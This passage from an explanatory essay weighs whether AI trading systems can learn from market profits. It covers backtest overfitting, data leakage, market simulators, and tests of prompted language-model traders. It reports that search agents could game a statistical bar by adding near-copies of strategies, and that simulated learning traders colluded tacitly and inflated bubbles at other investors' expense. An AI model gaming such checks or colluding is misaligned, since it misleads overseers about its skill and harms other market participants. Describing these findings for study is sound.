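Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations on the bell curve into a probability, *SR* is the observed ratio per period, *T* is the number of periods, and *SR*₀ is the ratio expected from the luckiest of the worthless strategies. The denominator adjusts for returns that don't follow a bell curve. γ₃ measures how lopsided they are, and γ₄ measures how often extreme values occur. A strategy has to beat *SR*₀ instead of zero. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), an experiment with AI trading models, 545 earlier trials and only 139 days of test data put *SR*₀ at 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, and none of the strategies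 came near it.

Correcting for the number of strategies tried shrinks mediocre Sharpe ratios by the largest proportion. Harvey and Liu give the example of a strategy with a ratio of 0.75 over 20 years, which would look very convincing if it were the only one tried. If it was the best of 200, the evidence is only as strong as a ratio of 0.32 from a single try. Very high ratios shrink much less, because the best ratio expected from luck grows slowly with the number of tries. Even a million worthless strategies would produce a best ratio of only about 2.2 over five years, so nobody could find a ratio of 10 that way by chance. Selection therefore weakens the evidence most for strategies with low ratios, where feedback was already slow.

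AI agents that search for trading strategies routinely risk picking one that did well by chance, because they run many backtests before reporting anything. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), language models proposed, tested and revised about a hundred strategies per search. In 37 searches, a strategy had to clear a bar based on how many strategies the search had tried and how much their results varied, and 36 of these searches ended without a certified strategy. In all 16 searches without the bar, the agents reported a winner. On data that the searches had not used, Gençay could not distinguish the results of any group of searches from zero.

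Agents could also game such a bar. The bar is the spread of all the scores so far multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of trials. A mediocre near-copy of an earlier strategy shrinks the spread more than it raises the factor, so adding near-copies lowers the bar for the current favourite. Gençay reproduced this in a controlled test and proposes never letting the bar fall.

### Only one past

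A program can keep playing new games of Go, but a market has only one history, and training on the same five years again adds no evidence. That history is also hard to withhold from a language model, because its training data includes accounts of what happened next.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the leak in *From Knowing to Doing*. They gave a model numbers derived only from prices and trading volumes. When it could also see a share's exchange code, it recommended buying more of a "defensive blue-chip", a description found nowhere in the data. When they hid the codes and kept the numbers, the model declined to trade in all 25 cases.

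Testing a model only on dates after its training data ends avoids most of this, but each new release leaves a shorter period to test on. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) points out that a model may have seen information from after its developer's stated cutoff, and that a search tool can return documents containing such information. Ordinary code can also leak later data. *Agentic Trading* (2026) gives the example of a moving average centred on today, which uses tomorrow's prices. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) lists a more thorough remedy, which is to train a model only on text written before the date in question. This requires a separate model for each date.

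Zhu and colleagues instead replaced company codes and dates with aliases throughout. They then asked ten leading models to identify the shares from the masked data, and the best model's first guess was right only 3% of the time. For the model they studied most closely, masking changed its stated reasons much more than its returns. With research tools, it typically lost 2.1% when names were visible and 1.8% when they were hidden, so remembering the companies hadn't made it any money in this case.

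Masking can also remove information a good investor would want. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) explains that the same announcement can signal trouble at a struggling retailer and discipline at a profitable technology company. But *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier study that found hiding company names sometimes improved predictions by removing distractions. How much masking hurts predictions probably depends on the task.

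Even a clean backtest can make a model look skilled when it isn't. Klement (2026) reports in *AI cannot pick stocks* that, in the masked test, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3% between January 2024 and April 2026, while the Chinese index returned 36.9%. Zhu and colleagues then subtracted what any portfolio would have earned from the market's rise and from holding the same types of share. The remaining return, which came from choosing particular shares, was negative for Qwen and every other model except Claude Opus 4.7, which had 0.2%. A learner trained on the raw return would have been strongly rewarded for holding the right type of share at the right time.

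Paper trading, in which a system places imaginary orders at live prices, prevents leaks because the outcomes don't exist yet when the system trades. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for AI-run investment, recommends this kind of forward test because masking can't guarantee that nothing leaks. But paper trading runs in real time, so a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would still need about four years, by which time its developers would have replaced the model several times. Paper trading also leaves out the effect that real orders have on prices.

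### Building a market to practise in

Recorded prices can't react to a learner's orders. An exchange keeps a limit order book, a list of the waiting offers to buy and sell at each price. A replay of a recorded book can show an order using up waiting offers, but the other traders' later orders stay exactly as they were, as *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) explains. In a real market, those traders would respond, usually to the learner's disadvantage.

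In a simulated order book, other traders can respond to the learner's trades. The simulator ABIDES can fill the market with traders programmed to do this. Newer simulators use neural networks trained to continue a recorded stream of orders, much as a language model continues text. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five of these networks on five American shares by feeding in large orders split into a hundred pieces.

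The simulated prices moved in the right direction but by the wrong amounts. In real markets, price impact grows roughly with the square root of an order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. In the simulations, it moved the price between 2.4 and 5.4 times as far. Real prices also recover a third to a half of the movement after the order ends, but the simulated prices didn't recover at all. A system trained in these simulations would learn to avoid large orders more than it should, and wouldn't learn that waiting between orders lets prices recover.

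Other designs, such as the one in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026), build in a partial recovery. The paper found that profits depended heavily on small details of how a strategy placed its orders. If the simulator gets such a detail slightly wrong, a losing strategy can look like a winning one.

A simulator can supply unlimited episodes, and learners need many even for easy patterns. The finance blog Alpha Architect trained a small network to trade an artificial share whose price followed a smooth wave. The training ran for 2,000 episodes of 1,000 simulated days, or almost 8,000 years of trading. The method was basic and a better one would need less training, but the pattern was also far more regular than anything in a real market.

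The more serious limit is that a simulator contains only the patterns that its designers put in or that a network learned from the same single market history. Practising in it can make a system better at carrying out orders, because the mechanics of an order book are stable and well recorded, but the simulator can't provide new evidence about which shares will rise.

### Patterns that expire

The WildML blogger built "four and a half" trading systems. The first never made a profit, and a later one earned the equivalent of one or two full-time salaries for 12 to 18 months while needing little attention. Then its profits declined, possibly because the market had adjusted to it, and the blogger moved on. Harvey and Liu cite research that similarly found that trading patterns performed significantly worse after they were published.

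Fading profits set a minimum quality for anything a system can learn from results alone. If a pattern lasts τ years, the evidence reaches two standard errors in time only if

$$SR > \frac{2}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

For results to show that a strategy is better than luck, the ratio must be above 1.6 if the pattern lasts 18 months, and above 7 if it lasts a month. A strategy with a ratio of 1 could be real and profitable for two years and still stop working before its results showed that it was better than luck.

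The blogger deals with short-lived patterns by finding new ones faster. Rewriting the simulator in a faster programming language made it about 100 times quicker, which shortened every round of training. The extra speed helps a developer react to new data, but it can't make the data arrive sooner.

### Many small bets at once

The best reply to these objections is that a system can learn from many shares at once. If it trades a thousand different shares a day, it gets a thousand results a day. With an edge of 0.01% per trade and variability of 1%, one trade a day gives a Sharpe ratio of only 0.16, while a thousand independent trades a day give a ratio of 5. A ratio that high takes two months to confirm, and luck alone would almost never produce it. One policy can learn from all these trades because the same kind of pattern may appear in many shares.

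The difficulty is the word "independent", because shares tend to rise and fall together. If the results of any two trades have a correlation of ρ, then *n* trades carry as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of just 0.01 reduces a thousand trades to 91, and the two months become about 21. At 0.05, they are worth about 20, and the wait is eight years. Traders can remove much of the shared movement by betting on some shares and against similar ones, but they would have to remove nearly all of it. Gençay found the same problem among strategies. A hundred that looked different behaved like six to eight independent ones.

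Shorter holding periods also produce more results, but the system pays costs on every trade. Zhu and colleagues' simulated market charges 0.2% for buying and then selling a share, twenty times the edge in this example, so a strategy would need to gain 0.21% per trade before fees to keep 0.01%. Pooling many small trades therefore works best for firms with very low costs, and high-frequency traders have done extremely well with it.

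Profit and loss works as a teaching signal for a particular kind of skill. JonLuca's two main arguments, that the reward is fast and that prices contain knowledge of the world, mostly apply to different kinds of trading. A system that makes thousands of trades a day gets fast feedback, but it learns about order flow and brief gaps between related prices. JonLuca hopes models will learn to judge things like how much a company's dependence on China will cost it, and the market may take years to show who was right.

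## What happens when learning traders move prices and meet each other?

When a trader buys an underpriced share, the purchase pushes the price up and leaves less profit for the next buyer. If enough traders learn the same pattern, it can disappear. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that this process has a limit, because prices can't fully reflect information that costs money to obtain. Suppose a fund spends $1 million a year researching a company. If the share price already reflected everything the research could find, the fund would lose its $1 million, so nobody would do the research and its findings would never reach the price.

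The market settles where research just pays for itself. If λ is the share of traders who buy the information, *G*(λ) is the extra trading profit it brings each of them, and *c* is what it costs, then

$$G(\lambda^*) = c$$

*G* falls as λ rises, because informed traders' orders move the price towards the true value. Some trading profit always remains, but only enough to cover the cost of the research. A trader who can get the same information more cheaply keeps the difference until others copy the method. Simonian (2026) builds on this argument in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* and expects language models to reduce some of the differences in what traders know. In the equation, a lower *c* means more informed traders, more accurate prices and a smaller gain for each trader.

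A Go program keeps learning from its games when its opponents improve along with it. A trader's reward, however, comes from the gap between price and value, and skilled rivals shrink that gap. Two traders who both know exactly what a share is worth can't profit from each other. An AI trader could therefore be better than every human and still earn almost nothing if most of its competitors were equally good AI traders.

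Competition also makes the remaining patterns harder to learn. If rivals halve a trader's edge, detecting it takes four times as many trades.

The history of computerised trading fits this picture. *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability*, a blog essay, reports that the returns of many quantitative strategies weakened markedly after the early 2000s, by which time cheap computing had drawn many more people into quantitative trading. The shared timing suggests crowding rather than luck, because a pattern found by luck should fade when the data used to find it ends, whichever year that is. But trading also became cheaper and faster in those years, so crowding may not be the whole explanation.

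### Traders that learn only from prices

Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, ask when a learning system would earn more than human traders. Their model has one asset, which gets a new true value *v* in every round. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value, for example because they need cash. Each human trader receives a private, imperfect signal of *v*. The AI traders receive no signal and see only the price *p*. Anyone who buys *x* units earns

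$$\pi = (v-p)\,x - \frac{\gamma}{2}x^2$$

where the last term is a trading cost that grows with the size of the order.

The AI traders use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how well each possible action pays. Here, an action is a rule for how much to buy or sell at each price. The traders choose rules with higher estimates more often but keep trying all of them. They start with different estimates and learn at different rates, yet Dou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, they all converge on the same rule:

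$$x = \frac{\mathbb{E}[v\mid p]-p}{\gamma}$$

The term 𝔼[*v*|*p*] is the best guess of the value from the price alone. A trader who understood the whole market but had no private signal would choose this rule, so the AI traders learn as much as their input allows.

Because the AI traders all use the same rule, they reduce each other's profits. A trader who follows it earns (𝔼[*v*|*p*] − *p*)²/2γ on average at a given price, so the profit comes entirely from the gap between the price and the best guess. Each AI trader is too small to affect that gap, but their combined orders narrow it, and the profit per AI trader falls to zero as their number grows. The model's equations also imply that once AI traders dominate the market, doubling their number cuts each one's profit to about a quarter, so their total profit falls too.

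Fully sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI traders in this model. They combine their own signal with the information in the price, and hold back some of their orders because they anticipate what the AI traders will infer from prices. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because such a human could always ignore the private signal and copy the AI traders' rule, so having the signal can't make the human worse off.

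Naive humans, who use their own signals correctly but learn nothing from the price, can still earn more than the AI traders. With the mix of traders in the paper's illustrations, they do so whenever the standard deviation of noise traders' demand is above 0.3, on a scale where the asset's value has a standard deviation of 1. Below 0.15, the AI traders earn more, but only if the humans' signals are of middling quality. Very good signals give the humans better information than anyone can infer from the price, while very poor ones leave hardly any information in the price for an AI trader to learn.

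The proof that the AI traders converge requires their combined behaviour to have only a limited effect on their own rewards, relative to how much they explore. A market full of learners might not meet that condition. The crowding theorem applies to traders that already use the learned rule, so it doesn't show that a large crowd of them would learn it.

### If an AI can find its own information

Real AI traders don't have to rely on prices alone. A language model can read company filings and news, and its owner can buy it the same data that a hedge fund buys. Dou and colleagues leave these sources out to isolate what reinforcement learning can extract from prices.

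The result that sophisticated humans always win depends on their having everything the AI traders have and a private signal as well. An AI trader that had an equally good signal and also learned from prices would not have this disadvantage. It would have an advantage over naive humans because it would use information they ignore. The finding that AI traders win only in a narrow range therefore applies to traders without their own information, not to AI in general.

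Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, expects human traders to stay in the market because they may have information that algorithms lack, while AI systems are better at processing market data. How long that division lasts depends on the kind of information. Models can already process published reports, but they may not have access to what a supplier tells an analyst over lunch.

If a hundred funds give similar models the same filings, the models will probably reach similar conclusions and trade away the same mispricings. Funds could avoid this crowding by collecting different information, but by Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, others will start collecting it too if it earns much more than it costs.

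Rivals can also predict what a learning trader will do. *Trading against Algorithms* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2025) models a market with a large Q-learning trader and rational investors. After the share price rises, the Q-learner raises its estimate of how profitable buying is and buys more, which pushes the price up further. Because this estimate depends on past prices, the rational investors can predict the Q-learner's next trade and profit from it.

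The Q-learner can still make money if other investors need to trade. Suppose many of them want to sell the share to offset a risk elsewhere in their finances. Their selling lowers the price, and the Q-learner learns that buying from them is profitable. In Banerjee and Szydlowski's model, this trading can leave investors better off on average, even though the Q-learner makes prices more volatile.

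### Learners that disturb each other

When a trader learns by trial and error, its experimental trades move the price for everyone else. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, measured how much this matters. They simulated a market for ten American shares, including IBM and Coca-Cola, and used reported holdings from 1982 to 2021 to estimate how other investors respond to prices and company characteristics. Returns in the simulation are partly predictable because unusual demand for a share tends to fade.

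One, two or five AI traders each control a neural network that decides how to split their money between a share and a risk-free asset. They see the company's market value and five characteristics, such as profitability, and their reward is the return over the next period. Gufler and colleagues compare them with a rational benchmark, a trader who sees the same information but also knows every equation in the model. No real investor knows that much, so the benchmark shows the best result that learning could reach. The average returns per period were:

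| Traders | Combined wealth, as a share of the company's market value | Rational benchmark | AI traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.2% | −1.8% |

In the benchmark column, even perfect traders earn much less when they are larger and face more competition. The AI traders sensibly learned to buy more when expected returns were higher and less when their own orders would move the price more. But five large AI traders didn't cut back nearly enough, and they would have done better to leave all their money in the risk-free asset.

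To test whether the learners had harmed each other's training, Gufler and colleagues trained one AI trader alongside rational traders and another alongside other learners, then tested both against the same AI opponents. The trader trained with rational partners did better by 2.8% per period in the market with five large traders, but by only 0.2% to 0.3% with small traders. While the other learners explored during training, their orders moved the price for reasons unrelated to the share, so a good decision could earn a bad return.

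Exploration mattered less in a second comparison. Gufler and colleagues trained a trader against AI opponents that had stopped exploring and used fixed strategies. With five large traders, removing the opponents' exploration recovered only 1.0 percentage point of return. The trader still fell 2.9 points short of the best response to those opponents, mainly because it was hard to learn how to respond even to fixed strategies. When the traders together held only 1% of the company's value, exploration made almost no difference.

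The experiment probably exaggerates the disturbance. During training, the AI traders chose their share of risky investment completely at random, and no real fund would trade a tenth of a company's value that way. Gufler and colleagues accept that real firms learn less in live markets, but point out that firms retrain their models regularly. Each new model then learns from prices that earlier models helped set.

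The AI traders also responded badly when the supply of a share rose for a single period. The price fell, and a rational trader bought because the price would recover. The AI traders had learned a pattern that was usually right, but not what caused prices to move, so they treated the fall as a drop in demand, which would fade more slowly, and bought too little. With five large AI traders, the price fell slightly further than it did with none.

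### Collusion without communication

Learning traders can also raise each other's profits. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market where two AI traders have exact information about an asset's value that noise traders and other investors lack. If both AI traders trade aggressively on this information, the price moves close to the true value and neither earns much. Both earn more if they hold back, but each earns the most if it trades aggressively while the other holds back.

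The traders use Q-learning and can't communicate. Each sees the asset's current value, its value in the last round and the last price. Dou and colleagues measure collusion as

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}$$

where π is the traders' average profit, π_*N* is what they would earn if they competed, and π_*M* is what they would earn as a perfect cartel. When noise traders had little influence on the price, Δ was about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

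The traders had learned a price trigger. They traded cautiously as long as the last price was close to what cautious trading would produce. If the price had moved much further, both traded aggressively for about two rounds and earned less, then went back to trading cautiously. To check this, Dou and colleagues forced one trader to place a larger order for a single round. It earned more in that round, but in the next one both traded aggressively and did worse. When the researchers hid the last price, the collusion disappeared.

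A simple learning rule can produce this behavior without any concept of punishment. Early on, the traders act mostly at random, and aggressive orders do best against a random opponent. As they explore less, both trade aggressively, which produces extreme prices and low profits, so they lower their estimates of what they can earn after an extreme price. An aggressive order after a calm price now leads to an extreme price and a poor next round, so its estimated value falls too. When that value drops below the estimate for a cautious order, both traders switch to caution, earn more and continue to trade cautiously. They still respond to an extreme price by trading aggressively, which makes departures from caution unprofitable.

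When noise traders have a large influence on the price, a trader can learn little from the last price about what the other trader did, so the trigger can't work. Profits were still well above the competitive level, but for a different reason, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". A large order can lose a lot if noise traders happen to push the price the wrong way. The learner then lowers its estimate of what that order earns and rarely tries it again, so it doesn't discover that the loss was bad luck. An order that did well by luck gets more trials, which correct the estimate. Over time, both traders abandon aggressive orders that would have been profitable, and because they both make this mistake, they both earn more.

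Better learning reduced these profits. Traders set to give the most weight to recent results had a Δ of 0.8 to 0.9, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for those that averaged over the most experience and so estimated payoffs most accurately. One trader could gain by using a better algorithm while the other kept a worse one, but both earned less if both improved.

Besides holding back, learning traders can create bubbles. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes simulated markets in which AI traders can plan several steps ahead and some other investors buy because the price has been rising. When there was enough of this trend-following, the AI traders learned to buy together, push the price above the asset's value and sell to the trend-followers before it fell back. They could also drive a price too low. They coordinated without communicating, although each had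 a reason to break away once the bubble had formed.

Collusion also appears when AI systems act as market makers, who quote the prices at which others can buy and sell. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026) describes a study by the school's researchers in which market-making algorithms kept their prices above competitive levels even after long training, and widened the gap between their buying and selling prices when uncertainty was greater.

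### Earning more without predicting better

The colluding traders already knew the asset's exact value. They earned extra profit by trading less aggressively, mostly at the expense of other investors. The planning traders profited from price movements they had helped to create. In both cases, a developer who looked only at profit would conclude that the trader had improved, though it had learned nothing new about the asset's value.

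In *The Limits of AI Trading*, a trader can follow the best possible rule for its information and still see its profit disappear because many others follow the same rule. Profit depends on who else is in the market, so a change in return doesn't by itself show a change in skill.

Self-play in a simulated market may teach copies of a trading system to cooperate at other investors' expense, much as a model can learn to pass a test without doing the task. Copies of a Go program can't both gain by going easy on each other, since one player's win is the other's loss, but copies of a trading system can, because the money comes from other investors. A developer could check for this by scoring the system's forecasts separately or by testing it against traders it hadn't trained with. Hiding past prices would have broken the collusion in Dou and colleagues' experiment, but a real trader needs that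 information.

JonLuca's argument that markets force a model to understand the world is strongest for a trader too small to affect prices. Such a trader can profit from an event only by anticipating it better than others do. As the trader grows, its reward depends more on how its orders affect the price and how competitors respond. The skill it learns in managing those effects may be of little use outside trading.

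### How much a simulated market can show

Researchers use simulations because they can't easily observe the same behaviour in real markets. Goldstein notes that public data doesn't show which firms use which algorithms. He also argues that experiments on algorithms transfer to the real world more readily than experiments on people, because an algorithm has no awareness of being in a laboratory.

That removes one problem, but a larger one remains because the real market may differ from the simulated one. In Dou and colleagues' collusion experiments, the rules never changed and every round revealed the asset's true value. The traders still needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second during American trading hours, that would take between about three and 8,500 years, and real market patterns often fade much sooner.

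Yang (2025), in a discussion of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asks whether traders would train for so long and whether they have enough observations. Learning in a live market is expensive, and conditions probably vary between episodes. A firm could train its system in a simulator instead, but the system would learn to collude with the simulated rivals. Whether the same strategy would work on real competitors depends on how closely they resemble the simulated ones. Dou and colleagues gave their traders identical algorithms in most experiments, though collusion also persisted when the two traders learned at considerably different speeds.

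The type of AI also matters. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had Q-learning systems and language models decide whether to withdraw money from an investment fund when others might do so too. The Q-learners coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. The language models reasoned about what the others would do, but held different beliefs and were harder to predict. Results from a simple Q-learner may therefore be a poor guide to how a modern language model would trade.

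The collusion experiments show that traders can collude without communicating, but because they are simulations, they can't show how much collusion exists in real markets. The nearest real-world evidence comes from retail, where Dou and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations as an example of AI pricing leading to collusion and higher prices. But petrol stations can watch a few local rivals' prices directly, while a trader in a busy market sees only one price that thousands of orders have moved.

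## How well do AI systems trade and forecast today?

Most public tests of AI trading use language models that were not trained to trade. A developer writes instructions, supplies prices and news, and lets the model decide what to buy. Later prompts may describe the model's earlier trades, but its profits and losses don't change its weights. These tests therefore measure how much trading skill comes from general training. The mastery claim is about systems that learn from market rewards, and there is much less public evidence about those.

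### Prompted models as traders

The largest record comes from DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds platforms for AI trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) describes two fleets of agents. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded their owners' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Every account ran the same Qwen model, which the owner could steer with sliders and written instructions. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its money.

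The agents could trade only 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value rests on little except popularity. They paid 2.3% on every trade, so buying a coin and selling it again cost about 4.5%. Skilled people might have lost money under these conditions too, but no human group traded under the same rules for comparison. The 3,505 accounts were not independent tests, because 1,544 of them bought the same coin within a single hour.

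The second fleet can be compared with human traders. From June 2026, several hundred agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that never expire and let traders bet on a price, usually with borrowed money. Most of the agents traded imaginary money at live prices. Over four days in August, they made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for retail accounts on the same exchange.

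That gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it is weak evidence. The 41% comes from 353 agent trades. If those trades were independent, its standard error would be 2.6 points, small enough to make the gap clear. But trades made on the same day tend to win or lose together, and Barton and colleagues found that ignoring this made their error estimates about 2.5 times too small. Correcting for this raises the standard error to about 6.5 points.

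The fleet's losses are better established. Between 8 June and 26 July it lost $217,000, and it would have lost $148,000 even without fees. The imaginary trades didn't move prices, so real ones would probably have lost more.

Some of the mistakes were basic. The typical position was five times the money behind it, in both calm and volatile markets. About 43% of positions were at least 3% ahead at some point in their first day, yet half of those closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues calculated that closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, but none of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable.

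A stronger model might not have helped either. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations to three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. When the models had to choose a trade, their choices ranked between the 48th and 51st percentile of the available options, about the same as choosing at random. One of the models, Claude Fable 5, cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheapest. The replays tested only short-term decisions made from fixed information, so a stronger model could still do better over longer periods or by doing its own research.

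*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) also found that general ability didn't predict trading results. In the study, 21 models divided imaginary money among 15 American shares for 50 trading days, and separately among contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens. The models' scores on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, had almost no correlation with their returns on shares (0.05) and a negative correlation with those on Polymarket (−0.38). With only 21 models, even the negative correlation could be due to chance.

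All 21 models made money on shares, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3% before trading costs. The study didn't compare them with a buy-and-hold portfolio, so a rising market may explain the gains. The ranking of the models means little, because a Sharpe ratio measured over 50 days is typically off by about 2.2, and the best and worst models' ratios on shares differed by only 2.0. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 models lost money, and the worst lost 58%.

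The most favourable result comes from Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*. They ran four agent designs on five language models each, which gave 20 combinations, and let them trade two shares and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. They conclude that the agents can consistently beat buying and holding, but their own figures support much less:

- Tesla rose 46.9%, and none of the 20 combinations matched it. The best made 40.8%, with slightly steadier returns.
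- Two combinations beat holding Bitcoin.
- Only one agent design beat holding Ether. Its returns were identical to two decimal places on all five models, so its five wins are really one.
- Most combinations beat holding the drug company BioMarin, which fell 6.9%. An agent can do that just by staying out of the share some of the time.

These returns also exclude trading costs, and two months is too short to separate skill from luck with 20 combinations to choose from.

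In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the AI laboratory Nof1, language models trade with real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* examines whether a model can trade "zero-shot", or without training for the task. In the first season, six models started with $10,000 each on 18 October 2025 and traded until 3 November. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, DeepSeek with $10,489, and the other four with between $4,126 and $5,799. Their combined balance fell from $60,000 to about $42,300. Nof1 has since run another season. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes the contest as a way to observe how models behave when real money is at stake. Sixteen days of trading with six accounts is enough to observe behaviour, but far too little to show which model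 trades best.

### What two years of masked prices show

In the longest test, Zhu and colleagues had ten prompted models trade Chinese shares using 548 days of past prices, with company names and dates hidden. Five of the ten beat the Chinese index after costs, but nearly all of their returns came from overall market movements and the types of share they held.

Luck could explain even the raw lead. Qwen 3.6 Plus, which earned the most, had an information ratio (a Sharpe ratio measured against an index instead of the risk-free rate) of 0.48. Over 2.2 years, that is only 0.7 standard errors above zero. The best of ten unrelated portfolios chosen without skill would be expected to have a ratio of about 1.

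The stock-picking part of the return was lowest for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at −77.8%. The four models with the lowest returns also traded the most, although the instructions had told every model that doing nothing was acceptable. At the simulator's prices, trading cost these four roughly 7% to 10% of their portfolios each year.

| Test of prompted models | Length | Traders | Money | Costs counted | Compared with | Result |
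|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barton and colleagues, first fleet | 21 days | 3,505 accounts, one model | real | 2.3% per trade | money paid in | 16.2% in profit |
| Barton and colleagues, second fleet | 69 days | 500–599 agents | mostly imaginary | fees only | retail accounts | lost money |
| Yu and colleagues | 50 trading days | 21 models | imaginary | none | each other | gains on shares, mostly losses on Polymarket |
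| Qian and colleagues | 2 months | 20 combinations | imaginary | none | buy-and-hold | mixed |
| Alpha Arena, first season | 16 days | 6 models | real | yes | starting balance | 4 of 6 lost |
| Zhu and colleagues | 548 trading days | 10 models | imaginary, past prices | 0.2% to buy and sell | Chinese index | 5 of 10 ahead |

### Systems trained on market data

Zhu and colleagues also tested 18 conventional machine-learning models in the same market, with the same costs. These models had learned to predict returns from market data recorded before the test began, not from the results of their own trades, so their training was not reinforcement learning. They were also tiny by current standards, and the slowest took about four hours to train on one chip.

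Fourteen of the 18 beat the index. The best returned 86.6%, almost the same as Qwen, but its Sharpe ratio was 2.0 compared with Qwen's 1.1, and its largest fall from a peak was 7% compared with Qwen's 24%. The trained models tended to hold low-volatility shares that had been rising for months, a classic style among quantitative investors. The prompted models favoured volatile shares that had just moved.

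This comparison gives the mastery claim modest support, because a few hours of training on market data taught small models something that much larger language models lacked. However, all 18 models used the same nine inputs, and 15 of them leaned the same way on all nine types of share that Zhu and colleagues measured. The models' 14 wins may therefore reflect little more than one successful style in one period. The best model's information ratio was 0.57, or about 0.8 standard errors above zero.

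Public tests of reinforcement learning on market returns are rarer. The Trade-R1 experiment, described earlier, had mixed results. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026), four language-model agents score American shares whose names are hidden, and a reinforcement learning policy turns the scores into a portfolio. DX Research Group has trained a model to imitate records from its own platform and plans to use reinforcement learning next.

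Test design matters even more for trained systems, because they can fit the period they learned from. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026) describes 28 runs of AI agents that ranked futures contracts. In 26 of them, the score on randomly chosen days exceeded the score on a private test by more than 0.2 on a correlation scale. A random day usually falls between two days that the system has trained on, so it is a poor test of how the system will perform in the future.

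### What outsiders can know about trading firms

The best trained systems are probably inside firms that don't publish them. High-frequency trading is the easiest case to judge from outside, because luck can't produce profits as consistent as Virtu's or those of the futures traders described earlier. No person could do the job by hand, since it involves reacting to other orders within a fraction of a second. But outsiders can't tell how much of the performance comes from what a system learned from rewards and how much comes from engineers' rules and fast connections.

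Investment funds are harder to judge. Chinese quantitative funds, which choose trades by computer, reportedly did better than funds run by human managers in 2025. But "quantitative" covers everything from a fixed formula to a large neural network, so we can't tell from this lead how much machine learning contributed. The lead may also have come from the types of shares the funds held, as it did for the prompted models in the masked test. Even a lead with an information ratio of 1 would be only one standard error above zero after a single year.

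Survivorship bias makes funds look better in such comparisons than they are. Suppose 1,000 funds have no skill, and their returns typically differ from the market's by 10 percentage points a year. If the worst fifth close and disappear from the database, the remaining funds will seem to beat the market by 3.5 points on average. About 31 of the original 1,000 would also beat the market five years in a row by luck.

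Individual success stories are an extreme case. Turning $10 into about $650,000 on a prediction market takes 16 doublings. If enough people repeatedly stake everything on fair coin flips, about one in 65,000 will win 16 times in a row, and that person is the most likely to talk about it.

Secrecy can also hide success, because a firm with an excellent system has good reason to trade its own money and say nothing. The lack of public evidence for a superhuman investor is therefore only weak evidence that none exists, though it is no reason to think one does.

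### Forecasting elections, prices and other events

Forecasting is easier to judge than trading, because people and machines can answer the same questions and one formula can score both. The usual measure is the Brier score,

$$B = (p-o)^2$$

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The human standard is set by superforecasters, people with records of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

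ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI systems new questions every two weeks. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that models had already passed the general public, but the best one still trailed superforecasters, scoring 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better). Its later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, or about a year of progress, and predicted that models would match superforecasters in November 2026.

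AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which ranked highest, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

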